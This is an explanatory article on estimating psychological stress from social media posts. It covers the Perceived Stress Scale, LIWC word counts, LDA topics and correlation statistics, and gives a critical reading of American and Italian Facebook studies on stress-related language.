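# Inferring Psychological Stress from Social Media Text

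## What is psychological stress, and how is text turned into a measure of it?

Inferring psychological stress from social media text means estimating how stressed a person feels from the words they post, whether or not the posts mention stress. Psychologists usually measure stress with a questionnaire about the past month, adding up the answers to get a score. Researchers who work with text recruit people who will fill in the questionnaire and also share their posts. They turn each person's posts into numbers and look for numbers that rise and fall with the scores. If they find some, a program can use them to estimate stress from the posts of people who never took the questionnaire. *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress Using Social Media* (Guntuku, Buffone and colleagues, 2018) used this method with 601 American users of Facebook and Twitter. Researchers have since tried the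 task with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

### Stress as a judgement about demands

In everyday speech, "stress" can mean a deadline or the feeling it produces. Researchers traditionally defined stress in similar ways, according to Susan Folkman's entry *Stress* in the *Encyclopedia of Behavioral Medicine* (2013). Some defined it as something that happens to a person, such as losing a job, and others as a response made up of bodily arousal and negative feeling, especially anxiety. In 1966, Richard Lazarus proposed a definition that joins the two, in which stress is a relationship between a person and their surroundings that the person judges to matter and to tax or exceed their resources for coping. Psychologists call this judgement an appraisal.

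Appraisal has two parts. AURA Lab's *transactional model of stress and coping* illustrates them with a graduate student who opens an email rejecting her manuscript. Her primary appraisal is that the rejection matters and hurts. Her secondary appraisal concerns what she can do about it. If she thinks she can revise and resubmit, she rereads the reviews and plans her edits. If she takes the verdict as final, she vents to a friend or tries to see the loss differently. Her stress may differ between the two cases even though the email is the same.

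On this account, a stressful event, such as an exam, is different from psychological stress, and a researcher can measure either without the other. Stress also differs in duration. The strain of the week before an exam is a passing state, while feeling overwhelmed by responsibilities month after month is closer to a lasting tendency, or trait. Guntuku and colleagues make a similar distinction between exam stress and chronic stress, and say they are interested in the chronic kind, but it is less clear whether their questionnaire measures it.

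### The Perceived Stress Scale

The questionnaire is the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS), which *A Global Measure of Perceived Stress* (Cohen, Kamarck and Mermelstein, 1983) introduced with fourteen items. A ten-item version followed in 1988, and text researchers usually mean that version when they refer to the PSS. The scale is meant to measure how unpredictable, uncontrollable and overloaded people find their lives, so its items name no particular event. Each item asks how often, in the last month, the person has felt or thought a certain way.

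Six items measure how often the person has been upset by something unexpected, felt unable to control the important things in life, felt nervous and stressed, found that they could not cope with everything they had to do, been angry about things outside their control, and felt difficulties piling up too high to overcome. The other four are positive and measure how often the person has felt confident about handling personal problems, felt that things were going their way, been able to control irritations, and felt on top of things.

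Each answer runs from 0 (never) to 4 (very often). The scorer reverses the four positive items by subtracting each answer from 4, so that a higher number always means more stress, and then adds up all ten items for a total between 0 and 40. Someone who answers "fairly often" (3) to all six negative items and "almost never" (1) to all four positive ones gets 18 from the first group and, after reversal, 12 from the second, for a total of 30. Reversal also reduces the effect of careless agreement, since a respondent who answers "very often" to every item scores 24 instead of 40.

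Cronbach's alpha is one measure of how consistent the answers to a questionnaire are. It normally falls between 0 and 1, and is higher when the answers to different items are more closely related. *Who's Stressed?* (Cohen and Janicki-Deverts, 2012) reports an alpha of .78 for the ten-item scale in a national telephone survey from 1983, and .91 in two online surveys from 2006 and 2009. These are good values for such a short questionnaire.

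A second check is to retest the same people, which also helps show whether the PSS measures a state or a trait. In data from Cohen's studies at Carnegie Mellon University, first and second scores correlated at .85 after one week and .82 after two. For the original fourteen items, Cohen and colleagues found a correlation of .85 after two days among students but only .55 after six weeks among people trying to quit smoking. Stress presumably changes while people are quitting, so the second figure may understate how steady scores are in ordinary life. Cohen and colleagues called the PSS a state measure. They expected it to predict health less well after four to eight weeks, and suggested averaging monthly scores to measure chronic stress. A single PSS score therefore probably reflects both how stressed a person felt in the past month and how stressed that person usually feels, and a researcher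 who compares it with several years of posts is comparing different periods.

To measure very short-lived states, psychologists can question people repeatedly through their smartphones. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* (Colman, Van Daele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 108 studies that did this, often three or more times a day. Of the 114 instruments in those studies, 84 consisted of a single question. Frequent questioning catches swings that a monthly questionnaire misses and relies less on memory, but few of the studies checked whether the short measures were valid.

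### What a score means

A PSS score is meaningful only in comparison with other people's scores. In the 2009 survey of 2,000 American adults, Cohen and Janicki-Deverts found a mean of 15.52 for men and 16.14 for women. Age made more difference, with adults between 25 and 34 averaging 17.46 and those 65 and over averaging 11.09. People with household incomes of $25,000 or less averaged 17.77, compared with 14.74 for those above $75,000. Individuals within each of these groups still differ widely. The whole sample had a mean of 15.84 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 7.51, so roughly two thirds of people would score between 8 and 23.

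The norms also differ between surveys. Men averaged 12.07 and women 13.68 in the 1983 survey, and stress appears to have risen a lot by 2009. But the 1983 survey was done by telephone and the later ones ran online, and Cohen and Janicki-Deverts say they cannot tell a real change from an effect of the method. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* gives a mean of 17.34 for 1,652 Americans during the pandemic.

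A high PSS score does not by itself mean that someone has a disorder. *Dr. Cohen's Scales*, the Carnegie Mellon University page where Cohen's laboratory distributes the questionnaire, states that the PSS is not a diagnostic instrument and has no cut-offs, only comparisons within a sample. Researchers often use cut-offs anyway. *Dental environmental stressors and their association with perceived stress*, a study of Palestinian dental students, sorts scores into low (0 to 13), moderate (14 to 26) and high (27 to 40) and describes this as the standard interpretation. With those bands, answering "often" instead of "sometimes" on one question can move someone from moderate to high. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, argue against such sorting for mental health measures generally, because it discards information about severity and misclassifies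 people near a boundary.

Perceived stress overlaps heavily with depression. In two student samples, Cohen and colleagues found correlations of .76 and .65 between the PSS and a questionnaire on depressive symptoms. They argued that the two are distinct because the PSS still correlated with physical symptoms after they statistically controlled for depression. The remaining correlations were .16 and .17, and the second fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so these results support only a slight distinction.

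The same paper gives firmer support to the appraisal account. Across three samples, PSS scores correlated between .52 and .70 with physical symptoms, while the number of recent life events correlated between .31 and .40. The two ranges should have been similar if the events themselves were what mattered. Part of the difference may come from how people answer, since someone inclined to report bad feelings on one form may also report aches on the next. *Researcher-Rated "Snapshots" of Stress* (2025) makes the related point that current symptoms, past depression and a neurotic temperament can all affect how people appraise what happens to them. Text that correlates with high PSS scores may therefore correlate with any of these too.

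### Counting words with LIWC

Researchers turn posts into numbers in two main ways. The older one uses a dictionary. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is software with a fixed list of words. Its makers, including the psychologist James Pennebaker, assigned each word in advance to one or more categories. Biester, Pennebaker and Mihalcea (2022), in *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims*, describe the 2015 edition as having 73 categories in a hierarchy, covering grammar (pronouns, verbs), emotions, time, and personal concerns such as work and money. Because of the hierarchy, a word like "sad" counts toward both sadness and the broader category of negative emotion.

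The procedure has three steps. The program splits a text into words, looks each word up in the dictionary, and divides the number of words in each category by the total number of words. Take this invented post of twenty words:

*I am not sad tonight. My friend made dinner and we love her soup, but I really hate my commute.*

| Category | Matching words | Count | Share of 20 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
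| First-person singular | I, my, I, my | 4 | 20% |
| First-person plural | we | 1 | 5% |
| Negation | not | 1 | 5% |
| Negative emotion | sad, hate | 2 | 10% |
| Positive emotion | love | 1 | 5% |

The first row is what psychologists call I-talk, the rate at which someone uses words such as "I", "me" and "my". To score a whole person, the researcher pools all their posts and computes the same percentages. Pooling matters because one word in a twenty-word text accounts for five percentage points, and one mention of a commute can double the negative emotion score. In a 900-word text, one word accounts for about a tenth of a point. Guntuku and colleagues kept only people who had written more than 900 words on each platform.

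The table also shows that LIWC mishandles negation. The writer says that she is *not* sad, but "sad" still counts as negative emotion. LIWC counts "not" in a separate category and doesn't connect it to the word that follows. Irony causes the opposite error. "Great, my car died again, love that for me" is a complaint, but "great" and "love" count as positive emotion. The dictionary also assigns a word to the same categories in every sentence, so "I" in a copied song lyric counts as I-talk, and a post about hating a film's villain counts as negative emotion, just as a post about hating oneself does.

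Such errors may make the score for a single post wrong, but they do less harm when a researcher compares many people over thousands of words. If everyone is ironic now and then, irony adds noise but does not favour any group. But if one group uses a word differently from others because of a dry sense of humour, a dialect or a hobby, that difference can look like a difference in mood.

### Learning topics with LDA

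A dictionary contains only what its makers thought to include, whereas a topic model groups words that tend to occur together in the texts being studied. The relevant topic model here is Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA).

LDA uses a simplified model of writing. Each topic is a probability distribution over words. One topic might give high probability to "rain", "cold" and "snow", and another to "fever", "cough" and also "cold". Each text is a mixture of topics, perhaps 70% weather and 30% illness. The model generates each word by drawing a topic from the text's mixture and then drawing a word from that topic. People don't write this way, but the model lets the algorithm work backwards from the texts alone, searching for topics and mixtures that would make those texts probable.

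One common way to do this starts by assigning every word in every text to a random topic. The program then goes back over the words one at a time and reassigns each, favouring topics that are already common in the same text and topics in which that word is already common. After many passes, words that often appear in the same texts end up in the same topic. The program doesn't name the topics, so a researcher labels each one after reading its most probable words, and another researcher might choose a different label.

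Once the topics exist, a user's score on a topic is a weighted share of their words:

score of topic *t* for user *u* = sum over all words *w* of P(*t* given *w*) × P(*w* given *u*)

Each word adds to a user's score for a topic by its weight, which is how strongly it points to the topic, multiplied by the share of the user's writing it makes up. Suppose "rain" makes up 0.4% of someone's words and has a weight of 0.9 in the weather topic, "cold" makes up 0.5% with a weight of 0.6, and "snow" makes up 0.1% with a weight of 0.8. The products are 0.36%, 0.30% and 0.08%, which add up to a weather score of 0.74%. "Cold" also belongs to the illness topic with a weight of, say, 0.3, so it adds 0.15% to the illness score.

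This is more flexible than a dictionary, where a word is either in a category or not, but the method still ignores how words combine in a sentence. Because the weights are fixed, "cold" adds the same amounts to weather and illness whether the person was sneezing or shovelling snow, and "not" doesn't change the weights of the word after it.

Guntuku and colleagues used 2,000 topics that other researchers had already derived from more than 20 million Facebook statuses. Unlike LIWC's 73 categories, which people created from ideas about psychology, these topics were based on what Facebook users wrote. A topic can therefore include slang, emoticons and spellings such as "soooooooo" that few dictionary makers would list, and it can capture a theme that no psychologist had thought to count. But topics also reflect how people wrote on a particular platform in particular years, whereas a dictionary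 category means the same thing in every study.

The researcher uses statistics to connect the results of both methods with stress. Neither method uses stress scores before that step. LIWC was not built to detect stress, and the topic model grouped words without information about how their writers felt.

### Connecting word scores to stress scores

The basic tool is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the points on a graph of the two measures lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relationship. To compute it, one takes each person's distance from the average on both measures, multiplies the two distances, adds up the products, and divides by a figure that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

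*r* = Σ(*x* − mean of *x*)(*y* − mean of *y*) / √[Σ(*x* − mean of *x*)² × Σ(*y* − mean of *y*)²]

Suppose I-talk makes up 4%, 5%, 6% and 7% of four people's words, and they score 12, 20, 14 and 22 on the PSS. The averages are 5.5% and 17. Multiplying each person's two distances from the averages gives 7.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 7.5, which add up to 12. The squared distances add up to 5 for I-talk and 68 for stress, so *r* is 12 divided by the square root of 5 × 68, or about .65.

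The square of *r* is the proportion of variance the two measures share. Here it is .42, so a straight line through the four points accounts for 42% of the variation in stress scores. Squaring makes small correlations much smaller, so an *r* of .20 corresponds to only 4%. On the PSS, which has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, an *r* of .20 means that someone whose I-talk is one standard deviation above average would score about 1.5 points above average. The figure doesn't show whether either measure influences the other or something else affects both.

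Age could explain a correlation between I-talk and stress. Younger adults report more stress. Suppose they also write "I" more often, so that people in their twenties average 17 on the PSS and 7% I-talk, while people over 65 average 11 and 4%. I-talk would then correlate with stress across the two groups combined, even if the two were unrelated within each group. To control for age and gender, a researcher uses them to predict each person's stress score and word score, then correlates the differences between the actual and predicted scores. A 24-year-old woman who scores 21 on stress when the prediction was 17 has a difference of +4. This method controls only for age and gender. Income is also related to stress, as the norms show, and could still explain a correlation that remains after these controls.

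Testing many words at once also produces false positives. Researchers call a correlation statistically significant when its *p*-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were really none, is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of .01, a researcher who tests 1,000 words unrelated to stress can expect about ten to pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Guntuku and colleagues started from .01, so they required a *p*-value below .00001 for each of 1,000 words and phrases, below .000005 for each of 2,000 topics, and below roughly .00014 for each of 73 LIWC categories. Few chance correlations pass these thresholds, but some weak, real ones fail too. Passing is evidence that a word's correlation with stress isn't zero, but the correlation may still be small.

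Correlations of this kind describe the people already in a study. To predict stress for someone new, a researcher combines many word scores in one formula, with a weight for each. With 2,000 topics and about 600 people, there are more weights than people, so the researcher can find weights that reproduce every person's score exactly, including the variation due to chance. Such a formula would fit those people perfectly but could be useless for predicting anyone else's stress.

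Held-out prediction avoids this problem. The researcher divides, say, 600 people into five groups of 120, sets the weights using four groups, and predicts the stress scores of the fifth. The researcher repeats this for each group, so every person's prediction comes from a model that never used their data. Guntuku and colleagues used this method, balancing age and gender across the five groups. They set the weights with elastic-net regression, which penalises large weights and reduces many weights to zero. They then computed *r* between the predictions and the actual PSS scores.

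That *r* measures how well the predictions follow the differences between people, but it misses some kinds of error. For example, it would be the same if every prediction were ten points too high. The held-out people were also recruited in the same way as everyone else, and all were American adults who were active on both Facebook and Twitter and willing to share their posts. A model that does well on them has not been tested on teenagers or on people who would have refused to share.

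## Which words and topics go with higher stress on Facebook?

Guntuku and colleagues recruited participants through Qualtrics, an online survey platform. Participants answered the ten-item PSS and questions about their age, gender, race, education and income, and the researchers invited them to share their Facebook status updates, their Twitter usernames or both. Participants gave informed consent and received an incentive, and the institution's ethics board approved the study. The 601 people who met the 900-word minimum on both platforms had a mean age of 38, and 265 (44%) said they were female.

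Guntuku and colleagues counted a mean of 1,238 Facebook posts per participant and 23.8 words per post. That is roughly 29,000 words per person, far more than the minimum.

The number of posts did not correlate with stress. Guntuku and colleagues had worried that people might stop using social media when stressed, and this result gives no sign of that. But they included only people with active accounts, so anyone who had already stopped posting was probably missing from the data.

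### A mean stress score of 30

PSS scores in the sample ranged from 6 to 39, with a stated mean of 30. That mean is hard to believe because it is almost two standard deviations above the average in the 2009 national survey. If scores in that survey followed a bell curve, only about 3% of the Americans surveyed would have scored above 30.

The figure is the same in the preprint and in the version Guntuku and colleagues published in July 2019. A scoring error doesn't easily explain it. Scoring each answer from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4 would add ten points to everyone's total and turn a plausible 20 into 30, but then nobody could score below 10, and the lowest score was 6. Forgetting to reverse the four positive items would give a typical person about 19. The figure may be a misprint. The data would settle the question. In the preprint, Guntuku and colleagues said they planned to release an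 anonymised dataset, but the published version omits that sentence.

A misprint in the mean would not affect the correlations. If the mean really was 30, the participants were an extremely stressed group, and the same words might not distinguish more stressed from less stressed people among ordinary Facebook users. An error in scoring the items would be worse because it could change the correlations.

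### Word categories and phrases

Guntuku and colleagues correlated each LIWC category with PSS scores, controlling for age and gender. These are the categories they list for Facebook:

| LIWC category | Typical words | *r* with stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-person singular | I | .22 |
| Adverbs | very, really | .17 |
| Negative emotion | hurt, sadness, anger | .17 |
| Negation | no, not, never | .16 |
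| Fillers | I mean, you know | .15 |
| First-person plural | we | −.18 |
| Affiliation | friend, social | −.17 |
| Positive emotion | love, nice, sweet | −.12 |

First-person singular pronouns such as "I" have the strongest correlation with higher stress, slightly stronger than words for negative feelings. People with higher stress scores also wrote "we" less and wrote less about friends and social ties. Several of these categories have no obvious connection with stress, so someone judging stress from a person's posts would probably notice "hurt" and "anger" but not "really" or "not".

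All of these correlations are small. I-talk's correlation of .22 means it shares just under 5% of its variance with stress. If both follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people with above-average I-talk also have above-average stress, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The order of the list is also uncertain, and negative emotion could easily come first in another sample. With 601 people, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) is about .14 to .29 for I-talk and .09 to .25 for negative emotion.

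Guntuku and colleagues also tested single words and phrases of two or three words. Those linked to high stress included "me", "I had", "feel like", "I don't" and "I hate". Others suggested strain or need, such as "struggling with", "tired of" and "I need". Low stress went with "excited to", "breakfast", "lunch", "a great year" and "joined the". The researchers took "joined the" as a sign of social inclusion, but the phrase can also refer to joining the army or a queue. They presented the results as word clouds, in which larger text means a stronger correlation, and did not print the correlation values.

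The phrases and categories overlap considerably. "I hate" raises a person's scores for both I-talk and negative emotion, "I don't" raises I-talk and negation, and the filler "I mean" also raises I-talk. A person who often complains in the first person will score high on most of the positive rows in the table. Guntuku and colleagues don't report whether negation, for example, still correlates with stress after controlling for I-talk, so several rows may reflect the same finding.

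The words "depression", "depressed", "anxiety" and "bipolar" also correlated with higher stress. Some people who wrote them were probably describing their own diagnosis, and the correlations are unsurprising because the PSS overlaps heavily with depression questionnaires. Guntuku and colleagues did not report an analysis that left out posts mentioning stress or mental illness, so their results don't show how much of the correlation between language and stress comes from posts that mention neither.

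### Topics and the names researchers gave them

Of the 2,000 topics, Guntuku and colleagues list five that went with higher stress and two that went with lower stress. They chose the labels themselves after looking at the words. The middle column shows some of each topic's most prominent words.

| Label | Some of the words | *r* with stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustion | tired, hungry, bored, sleepy, stressed, grumpy | .21 |
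| Feeling hurt | sick, tired, hearing, fed, bullshit, numb | .21 |
| Physical pain | feel, anymore, begging, knees, hollow, sympathy | .20 |
| Feeling sick | sick, crap, ugh, hate, miserable, icky | .19 |
| Losing control | lost, mind, anymore, control, reason | .19 |
| Family and eating | lunch, dinner, family, church, kids, hubby | −.13 |
| Travel | kings, Delhi, Leon, Mumbai, rocks, metro | −.12 |

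"Exhaustion" is a fair name for its topic, which also contains the word "stressed". Other names are more doubtful. The words in "feeling hurt" seem to come from "sick and tired of hearing this bullshit" and "fed up", which express annoyance more than hurt. The only body part in "physical pain" is "knees", which alongside "begging" suggests someone pleading on their knees. "Hollow" and "anymore" also sound more like emotional pain than physical pain.

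The label matters because the paper's abstract lists physical pain among the things stressed users post about. Guntuku and colleagues support the link between stress and pain by citing research on adults with sickle-cell disease, which itself causes severe pain. Stress does correlate with physical symptoms, as the PSS results showed, but this topic is weak evidence that stressed people write about physical pain on Facebook.

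"Travel" is the strangest label. The topic includes Delhi, Mumbai, "Indians" and "Mahal", as well as "kings" and "Leon", which together suggest the rock band Kings of Leon. All the participants lived in the United States, but the topics came from an older collection of Facebook statuses, some of which were evidently about India. An American could raise their "travel" score by writing that a concert rocks. The topic could also pick out users with Indian family ties, and controlling for age and gender wouldn't correct for that. The words hardly support Guntuku and colleagues' interpretation that people relax by traveling.

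The label "Family and eating" fits its words better. Guntuku and colleagues suggest that these users have good social support and make time for the people they love. But "church", "kids" and "hubby" also suggest a married, churchgoing household with children, and people who post about shopping and Sunday lunch may have more money. Since the researchers controlled only for age and gender, differences in income or marriage could explain some of the negative correlation.

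### Checking the significance threshold

According to their captions, every category and topic in the two tables is significant at .01 after the Bonferroni correction. It is possible to check this from the sample size alone. A correlation *r* has a *t*-value, which measures how large it is relative to the correlations that chance produces in a sample of that size:

*t* = *r* × √*df* / √(1 − *r*²)

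Here *df*, the degrees of freedom, is the number of people minus two, minus one more for each control. With 601 people and controls for age and gender, that leaves 597. Turning the formula round gives the smallest correlation that passes:

*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

The corrected threshold for LIWC categories requires a *t* of about 3.84, so the smallest correlation that passes is 3.84 / √(14.7 + 597), or about .155. The stricter threshold for topics requires a *t* of about 4.61, so the smallest correlation that passes is 4.61 / √(21.3 + 597), or about .185. Both minimums apply to the size of the correlation, whether it is positive or negative.

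I-talk, adverbs, negative emotion, "we" and affiliation all pass, and negation narrowly passes at .16. Fillers fall slightly short at .15, and positive emotion falls well short at −.12. All five high-stress topics pass, two of them narrowly. The two low-stress topics, "family and eating" (−.13) and "travel" (−.12), do not pass, and their magnitudes are too far below .185 for rounding to explain the gap.

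A correlation of .12 would need a sample of about 1,440 people to pass the topic threshold. There may have been a larger sample. *Quantifying Community Characteristics of Maternal Mortality Using Social Media* (2020) describes a stress model trained on 2,749 people who were recruited through Qualtrics, took the same ten-item scale and had written at least 500 words on Facebook. It cites Guntuku and colleagues for full details, but they describe only 601 people. Perhaps those 601 were the members of the larger group who also used Twitter, and the Facebook tables are based on more people than the text reports. With 2,749 people, every value in both tables would pass. Alternatively, the captions may be wrong about the correction, since even the weakest of these values has a *p*-value below .01 without it.

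If the sample really was 601, the two low-stress topics could easily be due to chance. Among 2,000 topics unrelated to stress, we would expect six or seven to reach a correlation of .12 in either direction, about half of them negative. "Exhaustion" is much less likely to be a chance result, because a correlation of .21 would almost never arise that way with this many people, even across 2,000 topics. In their abstract, Guntuku and colleagues say that stressed users post about exhaustion and losing control, while less stressed users post about breakfast, family time and travel. Exhaustion and losing control pass their threshold, but family and travel don't, and "breakfast" appears only in the word cloud, without a number.

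Even the correlations that pass the .185 threshold are probably a little too high, and a new sample would probably find somewhat weaker ones for the same topics. A topic whose true correlation with stress is .15 will pass only in samples where chance pushes the correlation up, so reporting only the topics that pass tends to overstate their correlations. This problem is worst for values close to the threshold, and all five of the high-stress topics are close to it.

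### Emotion words among Italian users

*Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015), an earlier study, provides a partial comparison. It began with 20 students at universities in northern Italy, who filled in an online questionnaire and passed the link on to Facebook friends. Participants also had to add the researchers' page as a friend so that the researchers could collect their posts. Of the 366 people who answered, 165 didn't do this or had privacy settings that blocked the collection. The remaining 201 had a mean age of 28.4, and about two thirds were women. The 165 people excluded had similar ages and distress scores, so losing them probably didn't distort the sample much. But everyone in the sample was connected through a chain of friends to the original 20 students and was willing to let researchers read their profile.

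The stress scores came from the DASS-21, a questionnaire with separate scales for depression, anxiety and stress. The stress scale has seven items, each scored from 0 to 3, on experiences such as finding it hard to wind down and being intolerant of interruptions. It is therefore more about tension and irritability than about the control and overload that the PSS measures.

Settanni and Marengo collected a year of each person's status updates and comments, averaging about 2,500 words per person. They analyzed the text with the Italian version of LIWC, but used only its emotion categories, and also counted positive and negative emoticons. Their study therefore can't confirm or contradict the American results for "I", "we" or negation.

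Sadness words had the strongest correlation with stress, at .29. Negative emotion words as a whole correlated at .19, and anger words at only .09. Anxiety words, positive emotion words and negative emoticons (.02) had correlations of about zero. Positive emoticons correlated at −.15, so people who used more of them reported slightly less stress.

The result for sadness is the strongest of these. Settanni and Marengo tested 32 correlations between eight language measures and four distress scores, and report no correction for multiple tests. The emoticon result has a *p*-value of about .03, and one such result among 32 tests is not surprising. The sadness result would pass even the strict threshold that Guntuku and colleagues set for LIWC, which is about .27 for 201 people. But sadness words made up only 0.63% of what people wrote, or about sixteen words per person over the year, so a few more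 or fewer could noticeably change someone's score on this measure.

Sadness words weren't specific to stress, either. They correlated at .34 with the anxiety scale and .22 with the depression scale. Someone who uses a lot of sad words on Facebook may be stressed, anxious, depressed or all three, and we can't tell which from these correlations.

### Younger and older users

Settanni and Marengo also divided their participants at age 25, because earlier research suggested that younger people disclose more about themselves online. The two groups had almost identical average stress, but their words were related to it differently:

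| Language measure | *r* with stress, ages 18–25 (90 people) | *r* with stress, over 25 (111 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sadness | .35 | .25 |
| Negative emotion | .34 | .06 |
| Anxiety | .25 | −.06 |
| Anger | .19 | −.02 |
| Positive emotion | .05 | −.05 |
| Positive emoticons | −.22 | −.09 |

For stress, only the differences between the age groups in negative emotion and anxiety words were statistically significant. Sadness words correlated with stress in both groups. Settanni and Marengo suggest that young adults express themselves more freely, while older users may be more careful about privacy or may not want to worry those close to them. They did not measure these motives, so this explanation is a guess.

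The age differences are uncertain, because the two significant ones have *p*-values of about .03 or .04 and Settanni and Marengo made several such comparisons. The result for anxiety words may also depend on one or a few extreme users. In the older group, these words averaged 0.26% of the text, with a standard deviation of 0.74, almost three times the mean. A percentage can't go below zero, so a spread that wide means that at least one person, and perhaps a few, used anxiety words far more than everyone else. With only 111 people, one extreme user can change a correlation a lot. In the younger group, the standard deviation was only 0.20. The correlation of about zero in the whole sample may partly reflect the same extreme scores.

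The American results also make it less likely that negative words stop correlating with stress after age 25. Guntuku and colleagues' participants were 38 on average, and their negative emotion words still correlated with stress at .17. The Italian correlation of .06 for older users is compatible with that, because its confidence interval, based on 111 people, runs from about −.13 to .24. The correlation may well be weaker among older people, but neither study provides enough evidence to estimate by how much. Guntuku and colleagues controlled for age but didn't report whether the correlations differed by age group.

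### Where the two studies agree

The US and Italian results agree most clearly on negative emotion words, which correlated with stress at .17 in the United States and .19 in Italy. The languages, questionnaires and LIWC dictionaries differed, so the similar correlations give some reason to think the link is real, even though the Italian result alone would not pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

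For positive emotion words, the American correlation was −.12 and the Italian one was about zero. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the Italian sample of 201 people was too small to rule out a correlation as weak as −.12, and the American correlation didn't meet that study's own threshold. Together, they suggest that you can learn very little about a person's stress from their use of words like "love" or "nice". Settanni and Marengo suggest that people may use such words out of politeness or to make a good impression.

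The results for sadness are harder to reconcile. Its correlation with stress was .29 in the Italian study. Guntuku and colleagues don't list sadness separately, but the lowest of the five strongest positive correlations they printed was .15, so sadness can't have been much above that. Chance could explain a difference of that size between samples like these. So could the questionnaires or the time period, since Settanni and Marengo used only the last twelve months of posts.

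### Later studies

The best test of the American word list would be to give the PSS to a new group of Facebook users. The closest to this is the model trained on 2,749 people, which predicted stress with a held-out correlation of .32. That result supports the general claim that Facebook language is related to PSS scores. But the maternal mortality paper reports no correlations for individual words or topics, and the test isn't independent if the 601 people were among the 2,749.

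Das Swain, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Social Media to Predict COVID-19–Induced Disruptions to Mental Well-Being*, studied 4,124 Facebook posts from 43 American students, who answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, social isolation, suicidal behaviour and resilience, but not on stress. They used changes in 50 LIWC categories over time to predict whose mental health had got worse since the start of the pandemic, which is a different question from who is more stressed than whom. The five most useful categories were past tense, certainty, thinking words, money and work, and did not include I-talk or negative emotion. That list might look quite different in another group of students, because the researchers chose their best model from 128 versions with only 43 people to test them on.

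In *Cross-Platform Difference in Facebook and Text Messages Language Use*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) compared the Facebook updates and text messages of the same 120 American adults. They measured depression, but their results also bear on I-talk. People used many more personal pronouns, including "I", in text messages, and wrote more about leisure and achievement on Facebook. Estimates from an existing model, trained on Facebook posts to estimate depression, correlated with scores on a depression questionnaire at .38 for the Facebook updates and .29 for the text messages. The Facebook texts were longer, but this explained little of the gap, because the correlation was still .36 after the researchers cut them to the same length.

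How often a person writes "I" therefore depends partly on where they are writing, and a rate that is high for a Facebook update may be ordinary in a text message. Public platforms also differ from each other. In *Facebook versus Twitter*, Jaidka, Guntuku and Ungar (2018) found that the same users wrote more about family, personal concerns and emotions on Facebook, and more about their needs and ambitions on Twitter. Among Guntuku and colleagues' own participants, I-talk was the strongest correlate of stress in Facebook posts but not in tweets.

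## What do these correlations say about a person's state of mind?

People who write "I" more often tend to report more stress, but the correlation doesn't show what they were thinking as they wrote. Guntuku and colleagues suggest a psychological meaning for almost every group of words on their list. They took these meanings from earlier research and did not test them on their own participants. Each correlation could also have a simpler explanation, such as what someone was writing about or who they live with.

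### "I" and self-focused attention

On the appraisal account, being stressed involves judging one's own ability to cope, which means thinking about oneself. Even a complaint about a deadline, such as "I'll never finish this by Friday," has the writer as its subject. Guntuku and colleagues interpret the more frequent use of "I" as this kind of self-focus. They add that self-focus probably helps people adapt to a stressful situation, but that rumination, or dwelling on one's bad feelings for a long time, harms health and well-being.

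Counting pronouns can't distinguish helpful self-focus from the harmful kind. *Me, myself, and I*, a study of self-reference in depression and anxiety, separates brooding, the more harmful part of rumination, from reflection. "Why do I always ruin things?" sounds like brooding, and one of its six words is "I". "I think I see what I did wrong" sounds like reflection, but it uses "I" at more than twice that rate, for three of its eight words.

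Most of the evidence on I-talk comes from research on depression. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) pooled 21 correlations covering 3,758 people and found an average of .13, with a confidence interval from .10 to .16. It included many unpublished results because journals tend to prefer positive findings. The correlation did not depend on gender or on whether a result had been published.

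*Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues, 2019) reports a preregistered analysis of 4,754 people from six laboratories in two countries. The correlation between depression and first-person singular pronouns was .10, or 1% of the variance. It held for "I" and "me" but not for "my", which LIWC puts in the same category. It also disappeared when people were communicating about impersonal subjects. A person's rate of "I" therefore seems to reflect their mood only when they are talking about their own life, and many Facebook posts are about other subjects, such as football or the news.

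Even when people write about their own lives, the correlation between I-talk and depressive symptoms depends on the topic. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) randomly assigned 457 American students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience, with matching music. I-talk correlated with depressive symptoms at .15 among those who wrote about a sad experience and at −.05, indistinguishable from zero, among those who wrote about a happy one. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in China, where students with depressive symptoms used more "I" when they recalled negative memories.

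Tuck and colleagues' figures also suggest a rival explanation for the Facebook result. Stressed people may have more bad experiences to write about, and people use "I" more when describing bad experiences. "I" made up 10.5% of the words in the sad stories and 8.3% in the happy ones, a gap of almost 0.6 standard deviations. Within the sad stories, a student whose depression score was one standard deviation higher used "I" only about 0.15 standard deviations more, so the topic made roughly four times as much difference as the symptoms. Topic can't be the whole explanation, though, since the correlation of .15 appeared among students who had all written about something sad.

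*The story of “I” tracking* (Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and found that in larger studies, the correlation between frequent use of "I" and grandiose narcissism was close to zero, although small early studies had suggested a link. People who are younger, female or of lower status did use "I" more. Guntuku and colleagues controlled for age and gender but not for status. Someone with a low income and a demanding boss may use "I" more because of their status, and also have more stress.

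Some evidence links social circumstances to the wording of tweets, but only for places. Mayor and Bietti, in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, analysed about 30 million tweets by US county and found more depression-like wording in more deprived counties. The people writing those tweets may not be the deprived residents, so this doesn't show that poverty changes how a person uses pronouns.

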